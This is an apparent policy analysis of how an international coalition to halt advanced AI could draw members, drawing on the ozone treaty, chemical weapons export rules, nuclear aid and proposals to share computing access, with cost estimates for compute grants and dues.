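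At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra expense the Protocol causes a developing country. The money goes to national plans, training and investment projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Developed countries pay in according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and can deliver up to a fifth of their share as bilateral aid. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

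The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, plus $80 million to cover the accession of China and India. The parties then agreed on $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. Donors have now contributed more than $4 billion.

China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both had stayed out when there was a trade ban but no Fund, and both joined soon after the money was offered, as they had said they would. This is fairly strong evidence that money mattered, although trade pressure was growing at the same time. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The OECD thinks this helped persuade China to bring forward its phase-out by five years. That decision was separate from joining, but it suggests that China's government was paying attention to export markets.

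The Fund increased the treaty's membership faster than it helped the ozone layer. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons rose from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone, and India's rose from 2,390 to 7,000. The treaty allowed this because developing countries did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999. Some countries hurried to build new CFC capacity to claim more compensation for closing it.

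*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the Protocol, argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over payments but failed to use it, and that the grace period made the agreement less stable.

The bans and the Fund probably worked on different countries. A ban threatens a country that sells to the coalition's members, such as South Korea, but does much less to one that could supply itself, such as China or India. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the two effects precisely, but it offers a plausible sequence in which the Fund brought in China and India, leaving such a small market among non-parties that almost no other country had reason to stay out. If this is right, the bans alone could not have produced the tipping point, and the Fund would have had to be much larger without them.

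### What the statistics add

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure how ratifications influenced one another. Wagner models a treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. Membership becomes more attractive over time, and each new member either speeds up the rest or, if free riding dominates, gives them a reason to wait. Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate which effect was stronger.

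The remaining states ratified sooner. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa of research on why states ratify environmental treaties, cites Wagner's estimate that this influence cut the average time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days. Trade relationships had the largest effect, an 11% reduction, ahead of reputation and fairness.

These numbers imply that the average country would otherwise have taken a little under five years to ratify. The estimate supports the idea behind tipping, but it measures only how much sooner countries joined, about seven months, and doesn't measure how many would have stayed out for good. It also depends on the model being roughly right. Countries that trade heavily with each other also tend to share allies and news, and may have ratified close together because they were all reacting to the ozone hole. An earlier study of the same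 treaty, by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), found no influence from other countries' decisions.

A study of six treaties and 175 countries by Eric Neumayer, described by Bellelli and colleagues, gives some support to the trade explanation. How much a country traded helped explain its ratification of the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not of the other three, which included the Kyoto Protocol. But six treaties is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

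*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental agreements that states concluded between 1945 and 2015. It compares the number of states that joined each agreement after it took effect with the agreement's trade-related provisions. The study sorts these provisions into 28 types that restrict trade or other economic activity and 20 that liberalise trade. Each additional restrictive provision was associated with about 15% more later accessions, after controlling for the agreement's age and length. Liberalising provisions showed no clear link with accessions. The suggested explanation is that firms in states outside an agreement react more strongly to the prospect of losing trade than of gaining it.

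The study also scores each agreement from 0 to 1 for how restrictive it is. An increase of 0.1 in the score went with about 29% more accessions, but this fell to about 11% once the study accounted for the number of original members, and the evidence for any link between restrictiveness and accessions became much less certain. Agreements that start large seem to be both more restrictive and more attractive to latecomers.

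The index also uses "restrictive" very broadly. It includes limits on production, consumption and the extraction of natural resources, and nearly all the agreements limit extraction. Only 23 agreements regulate imports from non-parties and only 32 regulate exports to them, so most of the evidence isn't about the kind of rule an AI coalition would use against outsiders.

The study may also credit trade provisions with members that would have joined anyway, a problem called a selection effect. Negotiators put these provisions in treaties about traded goods, which are often global in scope, while only a few states may ever be able to join a treaty about a shared river. The study removed four agreements that were formally closed to new members and controlled for subject, but neither step shows how many states had a realistic reason to join each remaining treaty. In the same data, agreements with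 a funding mechanism had about two and a half times as many later accessions as those without one. That comparison has the same weakness, so it can't show whether money works better than trade bans.

Governments can also apply trade pressure from outside a treaty. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) found that countries ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster if they had joined regional trade agreements, particularly agreements with clauses on ozone. The paper identified 44 trade agreements with such clauses. The agreements offered access to a market for all kinds of goods, a much bigger incentive than the right to buy refrigerants. But a government that accepts an ozone clause may already be planning to ratify, so selection is a problem here too.

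The Basel Convention, by contrast, generally bans trade in hazardous waste between parties and non-parties, yet the United States signed it in 1990 and has never ratified it. One reason the ban has had so little effect is an exception for separate agreements that meet equivalent standards, which lets American companies continue much of their trade. An exception like this can remove most of the pressure to join for a large holdout whose trading partners are willing to make such agreements.

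### The chemical weapons deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, and its rules on trade become looser as peaceful uses become more common:

| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | None |
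| 2 | Thiodiglycol, which goes into both inks and mustard gas | None since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics makers use in bulk | Exports need an end-use certificate |

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties with an end-use certificate, in which the importing country's government promises that the buyer will use the chemical only for peaceful purposes and won't pass it on. For the Convention's first three years, they could export Schedule 2 chemicals the same way. The Convention required its members to consider tighter rules for Schedule 3 after five years, but they have never banned exports of those chemicals to non-parties.

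The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. Its *§ 742.18 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)* requires a company selling Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party to obtain the certificate and submit it before shipping. Without one, the company needs a licence, which the bureau generally refuses. A sale to a party needs neither under these rules, although other export rules may still apply. The bureau also requires a licence to export certain related technology to any non-party except Israel and Taiwan. Taiwan cannot join the convention, but Israel can, so the United States has softened the penalty for a friendly state that has stayed out.

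If the Schedule 2 ban was a strong incentive, many states should have joined just before it began in April 2000. There was a small rush, with eight states joining in 1999, twelve in 2000 and four in 2001. Six of the twelve completed their paperwork between February and the deadline, including Colombia, Kazakhstan and Malaysia, which all had some chemical industry to protect. But more than 50 states joined after the ban had started, many of them after 2003, when the members adopted a plan to recruit the remaining countries through diplomacy and help with drafting laws. These late joiners were mostly small or poor countries that bought few Schedule 2 chemicals, so the ban barely affected them.

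The trade rules may have mattered more in countries that joined early. The United States ratified four days before the Convention took effect in April 1997, after its chemical industry lobbied for it and warned that staying out could endanger about $600 million a year in exports. But a country that missed the start would also have had no say in setting up the new organisation and none of its nationals among the inspectors.

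In 2025, only four states were outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel signed it in 1993 but has not ratified it. Egypt has long tied its membership to Israel's nuclear arsenal, and North Korea probably has a large stockpile of chemical weapons. After 25 years, these three governments still put what they saw as national security ahead of access to some chemical imports.

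Syria was also outside the Convention until 2013. In August of that year, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes in response. Syria joined on 14 September, the same day that the United States and Russia announced a plan to eliminate its chemical weapons. It had stayed out through 13 years of the Schedule 2 ban, then joined within weeks of the threat of force.

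The threat of attack led Syria to give up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again, and in 2021 the other parties suspended its voting rights. A government that joins to avoid an attack may hide whatever it can. Even willing members don't always comply. Lundberg and colleagues cite evidence that production of a banned CFC rose again in China, decades after the country joined the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer can recover from such a breach if inspectors find it in time.

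### Which conditions hold for AI?

The ozone treaty had help from circumstances that its designers did not create, and an AI coalition would have only some of them.

Production and use of CFCs and halons were concentrated in a few economies. In 1986, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for about 85% of consumption among the 20 countries and regions in the OECD's figures. The leading users could therefore shrink the market drastically by themselves. AI chip production, centred on Taiwan, is at least as concentrated, but open-weight models and published algorithms can spread anywhere.

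Customs officers could also trace much of the trade, because a CFC is a physical substance that a refrigerator either contains or doesn't. Even so, smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s, often by passing off new chemicals as recycled ones. AI chips are also physical goods that have to be shipped, but AI services cross borders as data and are harder to stop. A car or drug designed with a foreign AI model would be as hard to identify as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, so a coalition would probably have to leave such products out of any import ban.

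Substitutes were another advantage. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, said it could sell alternatives in volume within five years with the right incentives. They turned out to be cheaper and quicker to develop than almost anyone had expected. Texas Instruments, for example, changed its production process so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. Chemical companies that had fought the Protocol later supported stricter limits, because these increased demand for their new products.

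Existing AI systems could replace more powerful ones for many everyday purposes, and the MIRI draft would let people keep using them. But a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance has no safer substitute. AI companies would also lose the product they expect to be most valuable without getting a profitable replacement, so they are less likely than DuPont to change sides.

The biggest difference is how much a country gained by acting alone. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country made cuts, and about $3.6 trillion if others took part. The United States therefore had no reason to free ride. It could start cutting, help pay for poorer countries to follow, and still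 come out far ahead.

The founders of the ozone treaty were better off even before the first outsider joined. A country that stopped developing advanced AI on its own would get much less for its sacrifice. It would remove the danger from its own laboratories, but rivals would soon catch up, so most of the benefit depends on their stopping too. The founders of an AI coalition would therefore need commitments from each other before they could expect much in return.

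## What could access to shared computing offer a state that joins?

The ozone treaty's fund paid poorer countries to comply. An AI coalition could offer computing time as part of its incentive, since it is scarce in most of the world. AI chips are expensive, a handful of companies control their production, and the United States and China have far more of them than any other country. The compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, according to Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They also point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed, so a coalition could reserve it for members.

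A government would compare the computing on offer with what it could get without joining. If outsiders can rent the same chips, a free quota saves a member only the rental price, and the government might prefer the cash. If the coalition adopted MIRI's optional ban on such rentals, the quota would be worth more because a government could no longer rent the chips without joining.

### The forms an offer could take

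| Offer | Who controls it | Can the coalition withdraw it? | What a recipient could build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote time on a supervised cluster | The operator, with inspectors watching | Yes, at once | Small models, and services that run on existing ones |
| A reserved quota of hours | The operator, bound by a promise | Yes, but it may have to break the promise | Research programmes that last for years |
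| A data centre on the recipient's soil | The recipient, unless the coalition has an off switch | Only by disabling or removing the chips | National services and a local industry |
| Access to finished models | The company that owns the model | Yes, unless the recipient has a copy | Applications for clinics, farms or schools |
| A share of AI revenue | The recipient, once the money arrives | Only future payments | Anything, including things unrelated to AI |

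Remote computing time is the easiest form of access to give and to take back. Providers can offer raw access to the hardware, which suits skilled teams, or a platform with ready-made tools, which suits people who only want to build an application. Reserving a quota somewhat reduces the coalition's flexibility but is much more useful to a university, which can't sensibly hire people for a three-year project if it might lose its computing time after the first year.

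A data centre on the recipient's own territory gives it the most independence, but also poses the greatest risk to the coalition. O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace* that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the chips and models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, but with safeguards so that neither overtakes the United States in compute.

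An off switch built into the chips would help, and the MIRI draft would allow the Executive Council to disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the following year. Until such controls exist, inspectors would have to be on site.

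Finished models let a provider adjust its offer more finely. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use such benefits as a bargaining tool, suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best, or narrow models for a single field such as healthcare. The provider could also slow the model down, filter its answers and cut off access at any time. All of this depends on keeping the model on the provider's own machines, because the provider has little control once a recipient has the trained parameters.

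Money is the most flexible benefit, and Dennis and colleagues accept that recipients may value it more than computing or software of equal cost. But promises of money are hard to trust. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it. Companies have not been much more reliable. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with any excess going to a non-profit, but later moved away from that model. A halt would probably also shrink the revenue available to share, because much of the expected revenue comes from systems that the halt would forbid.

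### What the main proposals promise

MIRI's proposal gives little detail on shared computing. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as one way to encourage countries to join, but their articles on chips mostly set out what a member may do with its own hardware. Members would have no right to models that others had trained unless the owner agreed. The closest thing to a shared pool is in an appendix on how the agreement might develop in stages, where countries set up "pooled resource mechanisms" that save them the cost of a fully independent AI programme.

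A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. On paper, this addresses O'Keefe's worry about states that leave and take the hardware with them. It might also deter a government with a lot of chips from joining, because it could lose hardware it already owns if it later left.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan puts more weight on sharing. Its name refers to "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would make three commitments: regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting the first two. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose from a menu that includes subsidised models,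 help with adapting them to local needs, cash, and dedicated capacity for inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. This last option is close to a quota of computing hours. A state that broke the rules could be expelled, which would cut it off from advanced hardware and software.

O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to form the core, and leaves open whether other kinds of government could join. These countries contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, which gives them something to withhold. But China might stay outside the coalition and offer computing with fewer conditions. O'Keefe therefore thinks the coalition's offer has to be ambitious, and wants the likely recipients to help write it. MIRI's coalition would include both the United States and China, so a smaller offer could be enough.

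*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised plan. A single international facility would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, and all signatories would ban training runs elsewhere above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, the same ceiling as in the MIRI draft. Members would mainly receive the facility's discoveries, which would be shared equally. The facility would start with narrow scientific problems, such as cures for diseases. Shared computing appears only in a footnote, as an optional "compute bank" that members could use remotely while its operators monitored them.

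Discoveries are easy to share with one more country, but that makes them poor inducements, since a drug formula known to 100 governments will not stay secret from the others for long. An hour of chip time, by contrast, can be used by only one country. A state that joined for the benefits could also wait decades and get nothing, because Hausenloy and colleagues want the facility to stop building if it cannot prove its systems safe. They acknowledge that admitting everyone conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries could take part in the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. The other countries would be giving up their own advanced AI in return for promised benefits from a laboratory they could not enter.

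Other writers have proposed softer versions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool members' money to develop or buy AI systems and distribute them to groups the market serves badly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and observes that in many treaties one side provides benefits in exchange for the other's concessions. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, sharing could even appeal to leading AI states that want a bigger share of the world market. That appeal would make sharing easier to fund, though a recipient might reasonably wonder whether the aim was to help it or to gain a customer.

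Dennis and colleagues, whose survey doesn't propose a treaty, see benefit sharing as a way to get countries to accept safety rules. They think it can work only if the provider's promises are credible and the recipient has the means to use what it gets.

### What 1,000 chips are worth

If a coalition gave each small member the use of 1,000 H100-equivalents for a year, each would receive 8.76 million chip-hours (1,000 chips × 8,760 hours).

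Hardware and electricity give a lower limit on the cost. At MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. Spread over four years of use, that is $7.8 million a year, or 89 cents an hour for each chip. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the 1,000 chips alone would use about 6.1 million kilowatt-hours a year, which adds $0.6 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is roughly 96 cents per chip-hour, excluding buildings, cooling, networking and staff.

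Renting costs more, and the price depends on the supplier, the length of the contract and demand. Each $1 increase in the hourly price adds $8.76 million to the value of the grant. The following table uses three illustrative prices and two invented countries. Country A has an economy of $40 billion and spends 1% of it, or $400 million, on public research. Country B is poorer, with an economy of $15 billion, and spends 0.3%, or $45 million.

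| Price per chip-hour | Value of the grant | Share of A's research budget | Share of B's research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $17.5 million | 4% | 39% |
| $3 | $26.3 million | 7% | 58% |
| $4 | $35.0 million | 9% | 78% |

For country A, the grant is a pleasant extra, about as much as it might spend on one good research institute. For country B, the rental price of the hours, which the table uses, is more than half of its $45 million research budget. B would probably never choose to spend that much of its budget on AI chips, so the grant may be worth much less to it than that price.

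The hours would support a fair amount of work. If country A divided them among 500 research groups, each could keep two chips busy all year. If it put them all into training, the cluster would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 11.7 days, so it could do about 31 of the largest legal runs in a year. Each would use a third of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3. However, runs above 10^22 operations need approval, and the cluster would pass that level in less than three hours. A recipient could therefore use its quota without approval only for small experiments and for running existing models.

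The cost rises quickly as more states join. Giving the same quota to 100 countries would take 100,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity of a single very large data centre. At $3 an hour, that computing would be worth $2.6 billion a year. Two years of it would be worth more than donors have paid into the ozone treaty's fund since 1991, which is a little over $4 billion. At the hardware-and-power cost of 96 cents an hour, it would come to about $840 million a year. The lower figure applies if the founders have idle chips. A halt might leave them with many, because the companies that now train new models on huge clusters would need other uses for them.

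### What governments already share

Most public computing programmes serve a country's own researchers. The United States has a National AI Research Resource for academics, and Britain has been developing a similar one. Dennis and colleagues note that these programmes are concentrated in high-income countries and may be widening the gap with poorer ones.

The European Union's programme is the most relevant to a coalition because it crosses borders. EuroHPC, founded in 2018, combines EU and national money to buy supercomputers and allocates time on them. It also runs the EU's "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical support. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 of them. Countries outside the EU can take part by associating themselves with the EU's research or digital programmes and contributing money, as Norway and Turkey have done.

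Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, private data centres supply chips and the Indian government covers part of the price for approved users. In 2025 officials put the pool at about 38,000 chips, available for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The grant of 1,000 chips in the example above would add less than 3% to what India already offers its own researchers, so a coalition that wanted India to join would need to offer something else.

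A large pool of computing is useful only if people can get time on it. A coalition that promised a quota would need to publish how long applicants wait and how many hours go unused. Members might otherwise find that most of their 8.76 million hours were available at inconvenient times.

In return for access, countries that join EuroHPC commit to paying and following the programme's rules, but they don't have to limit the AI they build. CERN works in much the same way, with members funding a machine that none of them could easily afford alone. Both show that governments will accept expensive shared equipment being located in another country. They are weak evidence that access could persuade a government to give up something it wants, because members give up little besides money.

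The bargain over nuclear power is a closer parallel, since countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and were promised peaceful nuclear technology in return. O'Keefe uses it as his model, but acknowledges that some people in poorer countries feel less has been shared than they were led to expect.

### Why a state might turn the offer down

A recipient has most reason to fear the coalition's power to withdraw access. Suppose a country moves its hospital software and tax system onto a shared cluster, and the host later cuts it off over an unrelated dispute. The country would be worse off than if it had never joined. Dennis and colleagues raise this danger and add that the conditions attached to access can do damage even if nobody cuts it off. For example, a provider might require recipients to use only its own cloud services or forbid them to develop competing models.

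A coalition could reduce the risk by promising to cut access only after a formal finding that a member had broken the agreement and several months' notice. It could also spread each member's computing hours over clusters in two or three countries. Under the MIRI draft's vetoes, neither Washington nor Beijing could have the council cut off a third country without the other's agreement, which gives some protection to a friend of either power. But the vetoes wouldn't stop a host country from shutting down clusters on its own territory, and they offer little protection to a country that has annoyed both powers.

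*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that providers could put valuable assets in escrow, which they would lose if they broke their promises, and build trust through small, reversible steps. It also raises the harder problem that a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to break any promise with little consequence, and that others could foresee this and refuse the deal. A verified halt would help by preventing the leaders from getting that far ahead, so the offer of computing is more believable as part of a strict agreement than a loose one.

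Many countries also lack what they need to use the computing hours. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Remote access removes the need for a local power station, but people still have to collect the data and write the software. Skilled people often leave, and in 2022 reportedly only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Dennis and colleagues conclude that any one of these resources may have limited value without the others. That is a good reason to attach training and funding to a computing quota. It is also a reason to start with countries that have researchers but few chips.

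A coalition that offered only access to finished models would be competing with open-weight models that are close to free. In late 2026 the best of these are some months behind the strongest closed models. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times.

But running the model still takes chips. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of one leading paid model, a million tokens (fragments of words) in and a million out, cost $18 a month. That was about 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per token have been falling fast, so these percentages overstate the problem now. Cost is probably still a problem for a hospital network or a school system that needs billions of tokens. A free model makes computing time more valuable to such a user, because it can use that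 time without paying for software. Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for offering model access but strengthen the case for offering chips.

A halt would forbid the large training runs that open-weight developers need to catch up with closed models, so closed models could keep their lead of several months indefinitely. Access to the closed models would then be a modest but lasting benefit.

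### Why the coalition might hesitate

Chips that go to new members are not available to the founders. Dennis and colleagues note that moving resources away from leading developers could slow progress at the frontier, which is a serious objection in an AI race but hardly one for a coalition that wants to stop such progress. Chips could still be scarce, because the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips. The cap should allow old chips to be replaced and approved uses to expand modestly, but that may not be enough for generous quotas for a hundred countries. If supplies were tight, hosts would be tempted to serve their own hospitals and companies first.

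The other worry is that sharing spreads dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues describe how wider access could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how extra resources could bring new competitors into a race. The coalition's supervision deals fairly well with the danger of new competitors. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so an operator could link a shared cluster's chips with slow cables that let it run models but not train large ones. A hosted data centre would be riskier, since its owner could try to rewire it.

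Supervision works less well against misuse of existing models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what people do with a running model, and they considered this less pressing because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence. That judgement is now out of date, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Computing time meant only for inference could therefore support work that the agreement prohibits. Operators would need to check what recipients ask the models to do, and many governments would dislike having foreigners read their queries.

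Sharing computing may also make the coalition's inspections easier. CNAS advises Washington to support useful AI applications abroad partly because this would reduce other countries' demand for their own advanced computing. Inspectors would have less to find and watch in a country that relies on a shared cluster instead of building a large one.

That benefit is largest in countries with few chips and small budgets, where the offer is also most attractive. The use of 1,000 chips a year might well win some of them over. For states that could break a halt by themselves, a computing quota is worth almost nothing compared with what they would have to give up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that a state asked to abandon a major AI programme may want a share of power, such as a say in how others build and use their most advanced systems, because benefits alone would leave it with little if the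 provider broke the deal. In the MIRI draft, a share of power would mean a seat on the Executive Council.

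## Do money and technical help persuade poorer states to join?

A computing quota would matter most to poorer states, but to join they would have to write and enforce new laws, admit inspectors, turn away some business and possibly pay dues. Help would give them a reason to join only if it more than made up for these burdens.

### What joining would cost

International organisations often divide their expenses the way the United Nations does. The UN starts from each country's gross national income, makes an allowance for debt, and discounts the income of countries that are poorer than average per person. The discount is 80% of the gap, so if a country's income per person is half the average, the UN counts only 60% of its income. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's share of the budget for 2025 to 2027 at between 0.001%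 and 22%. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest members, pay at most 0.01%. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, must base its dues on this scale as far as possible, with a maximum of 25% for any member.

If an AI agreement had a budget of $500 million a year and used the UN's percentages, its members would owe these amounts:

| Country | Share | Yearly dues |
|---|---|---|
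| Bhutan (the minimum) | 0.001% | $5,000 |
| Ethiopia (the cap for least developed countries) | 0.010% | $50,000 |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $185,000 |
| Nigeria | 0.150% | $750,000 |
| India | 1.106% | $5.5 million |
| China | 20.004% | $100 million |
| United States | 22.000% | $110 million |

A treaty with fewer members than the UN has to raise its members' percentages so that they still add up to 100. The United States has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), so Botswana's share of that budget is 0.017% instead of 0.013%. Even so, the convention billed Bhutan $183 and Benin $916 for 2025. An AI coalition without the United States and China would have to multiply most shares by about 1.7, even if every other country joined. Kenya would then owe about $319,000, whereas under the MIRI draft it would owe nothing unless it joined the Executive Council.

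Carrying out the rules costs more than the dues. Suppose a small country sets up an office of 20 people to enforce the agreement, at $30,000 per person a year, including equipment. The office would cost $600,000 a year, which is 12 times Ethiopia's dues and 120 times Bhutan's. Its staff would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, including any owned by universities, banks or phone companies.

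Poorer states may find it harder to recruit qualified staff than to pay them. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the United Nations reported that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, compared with 59% of all members. A government without a strategy probably has few officials who could audit a data centre.

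Inspections would be a light burden for a country with no large clusters, since inspectors would mostly be confirming that it had none. The burden would grow as the country built data centres.

Forgone business is the hardest cost of joining to estimate. A country with no AI developers gives up nothing today by joining, but it may lose the chance to attract a company that wants to escape stricter rules elsewhere. It may also lose a cheap supplier if the coalition bans AI services from outsiders. A fund can't easily compensate for business that might never have come. It can pay for a regulator, whose costs are easy to count, much as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for the extra cost of complying. The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. A $600,000-a-year office in each would cost about $55 million a year.

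### The nuclear bargain

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, sets out part of what countries without nuclear weapons get for promising not to build them. It affirms their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Parties able to help others must do so, taking into account the needs of developing regions. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes this as a system of rewards for giving up the bomb, though Article IV doesn't specify any amount of money.

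Much of the practical help comes from the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957, well before the treaty. The programme supplies equipment, experts and training, much of it unrelated to power stations. A project might equip a cancer clinic for radiotherapy, or sterilise insects with radiation to stop a crop pest from breeding. Governments fund the programme mainly through voluntary contributions. The target in the early 2020s was around €90 million a year, or about €600,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries and territories receiving help.

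Countries outside the treaty have received this help too. Eligibility depends on belonging to the agency, and India, Pakistan and Israel all belong. The agency's statute also forbids it to attach political conditions that the statute doesn't provide for. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2009 report by the US Congress's auditors, lists payments to countries outside the treaty from 1997 through 2007 and aid in 2007 to countries that had no comprehensive inspection agreement in force.

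A government that wanted a radiotherapy clinic could ask the agency for one without signing the treaty. Because the agency's aid was not reserved for signatories, it probably explains little of the treaty's near-universal membership.

Reactors and fuel were easier to withhold. In 1992 the main supplier countries agreed to sell them only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 they made an exception for India, even though it had tested nuclear weapons. A coalition that makes exceptions for large markets gives other large countries a reason to hold out for the same treatment.

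### Did nuclear aid buy restraint?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined whether peaceful nuclear aid makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, using more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. About 80% of the countries that started weapons programmes did so after receiving civilian aid. Countries that received more aid were more likely to start one, particularly if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues this is because reactors and trained staff make a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident of succeeding.

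The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many countries with no interest in a bomb also had peaceful agreements. The comparison between countries that received more aid and those that received less is better evidence.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) studied the IAEA's technical assistance programme, which earlier work had left out. It separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, from projects in fields such as medicine. Fuel-cycle aid was associated with a significantly higher likelihood that a country would pursue nuclear weapons, even though the programme was meant to reward countries for not pursuing them.

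The dispute is mostly about whether nuclear aid causes proliferation. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the aid may be a result of its plans. Researchers can control for a country's wealth and rivalries, but they can't observe secret intentions. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the danger to a much narrower class of help, such as weapon designs or plants that make bomb-grade material. Countries that received this kind of help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

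Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or get the bomb. These programmes add technical capacity, but they also make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions, for example if its power stations need foreign fuel. Miller attributes these restraining effects largely to governments that worried about proliferation and acted to prevent it, rather than to the technology itself.

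Hymans (2011) uses a case study of Tito's Yugoslavia to argue that civil nuclear cooperation may often have held back the weapons capacity of developing countries. This is plausible because physicists with foreign training and contacts have more chances to leave the country. But one case can't show how common the effect was.

None of this is evidence that aid persuaded governments to give up a bomb they wanted. Politics also affected who received aid. Countries that disagreed with the United States on policy were more likely to receive IAEA aid when they sat on the agency's board or had made significant concessions on non-proliferation. The aid therefore looks more like a reward for particular concessions than a general benefit of membership.

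For an AI coalition, the type of help probably matters more than the amount. Paying for a regulator, or for a hospital to use an existing model, is like funding a radiotherapy clinic. Teaching engineers to link thousands of chips for training is more like helping a country with the nuclear fuel cycle. The two kinds of help are harder to separate in AI, because they involve many of the same skills and the same chips can often be used for both. But an engineer who has learned to train large models still can't do it in a country with few chips.

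### What exists for AI in 2026

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, and the UN's members asked the secretary-general for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. The UN's response, a July 2025 report, proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly from governments and philanthropies. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity write a national strategy, train people and set up basic computing. Technology platforms could also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion that way would require $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower.

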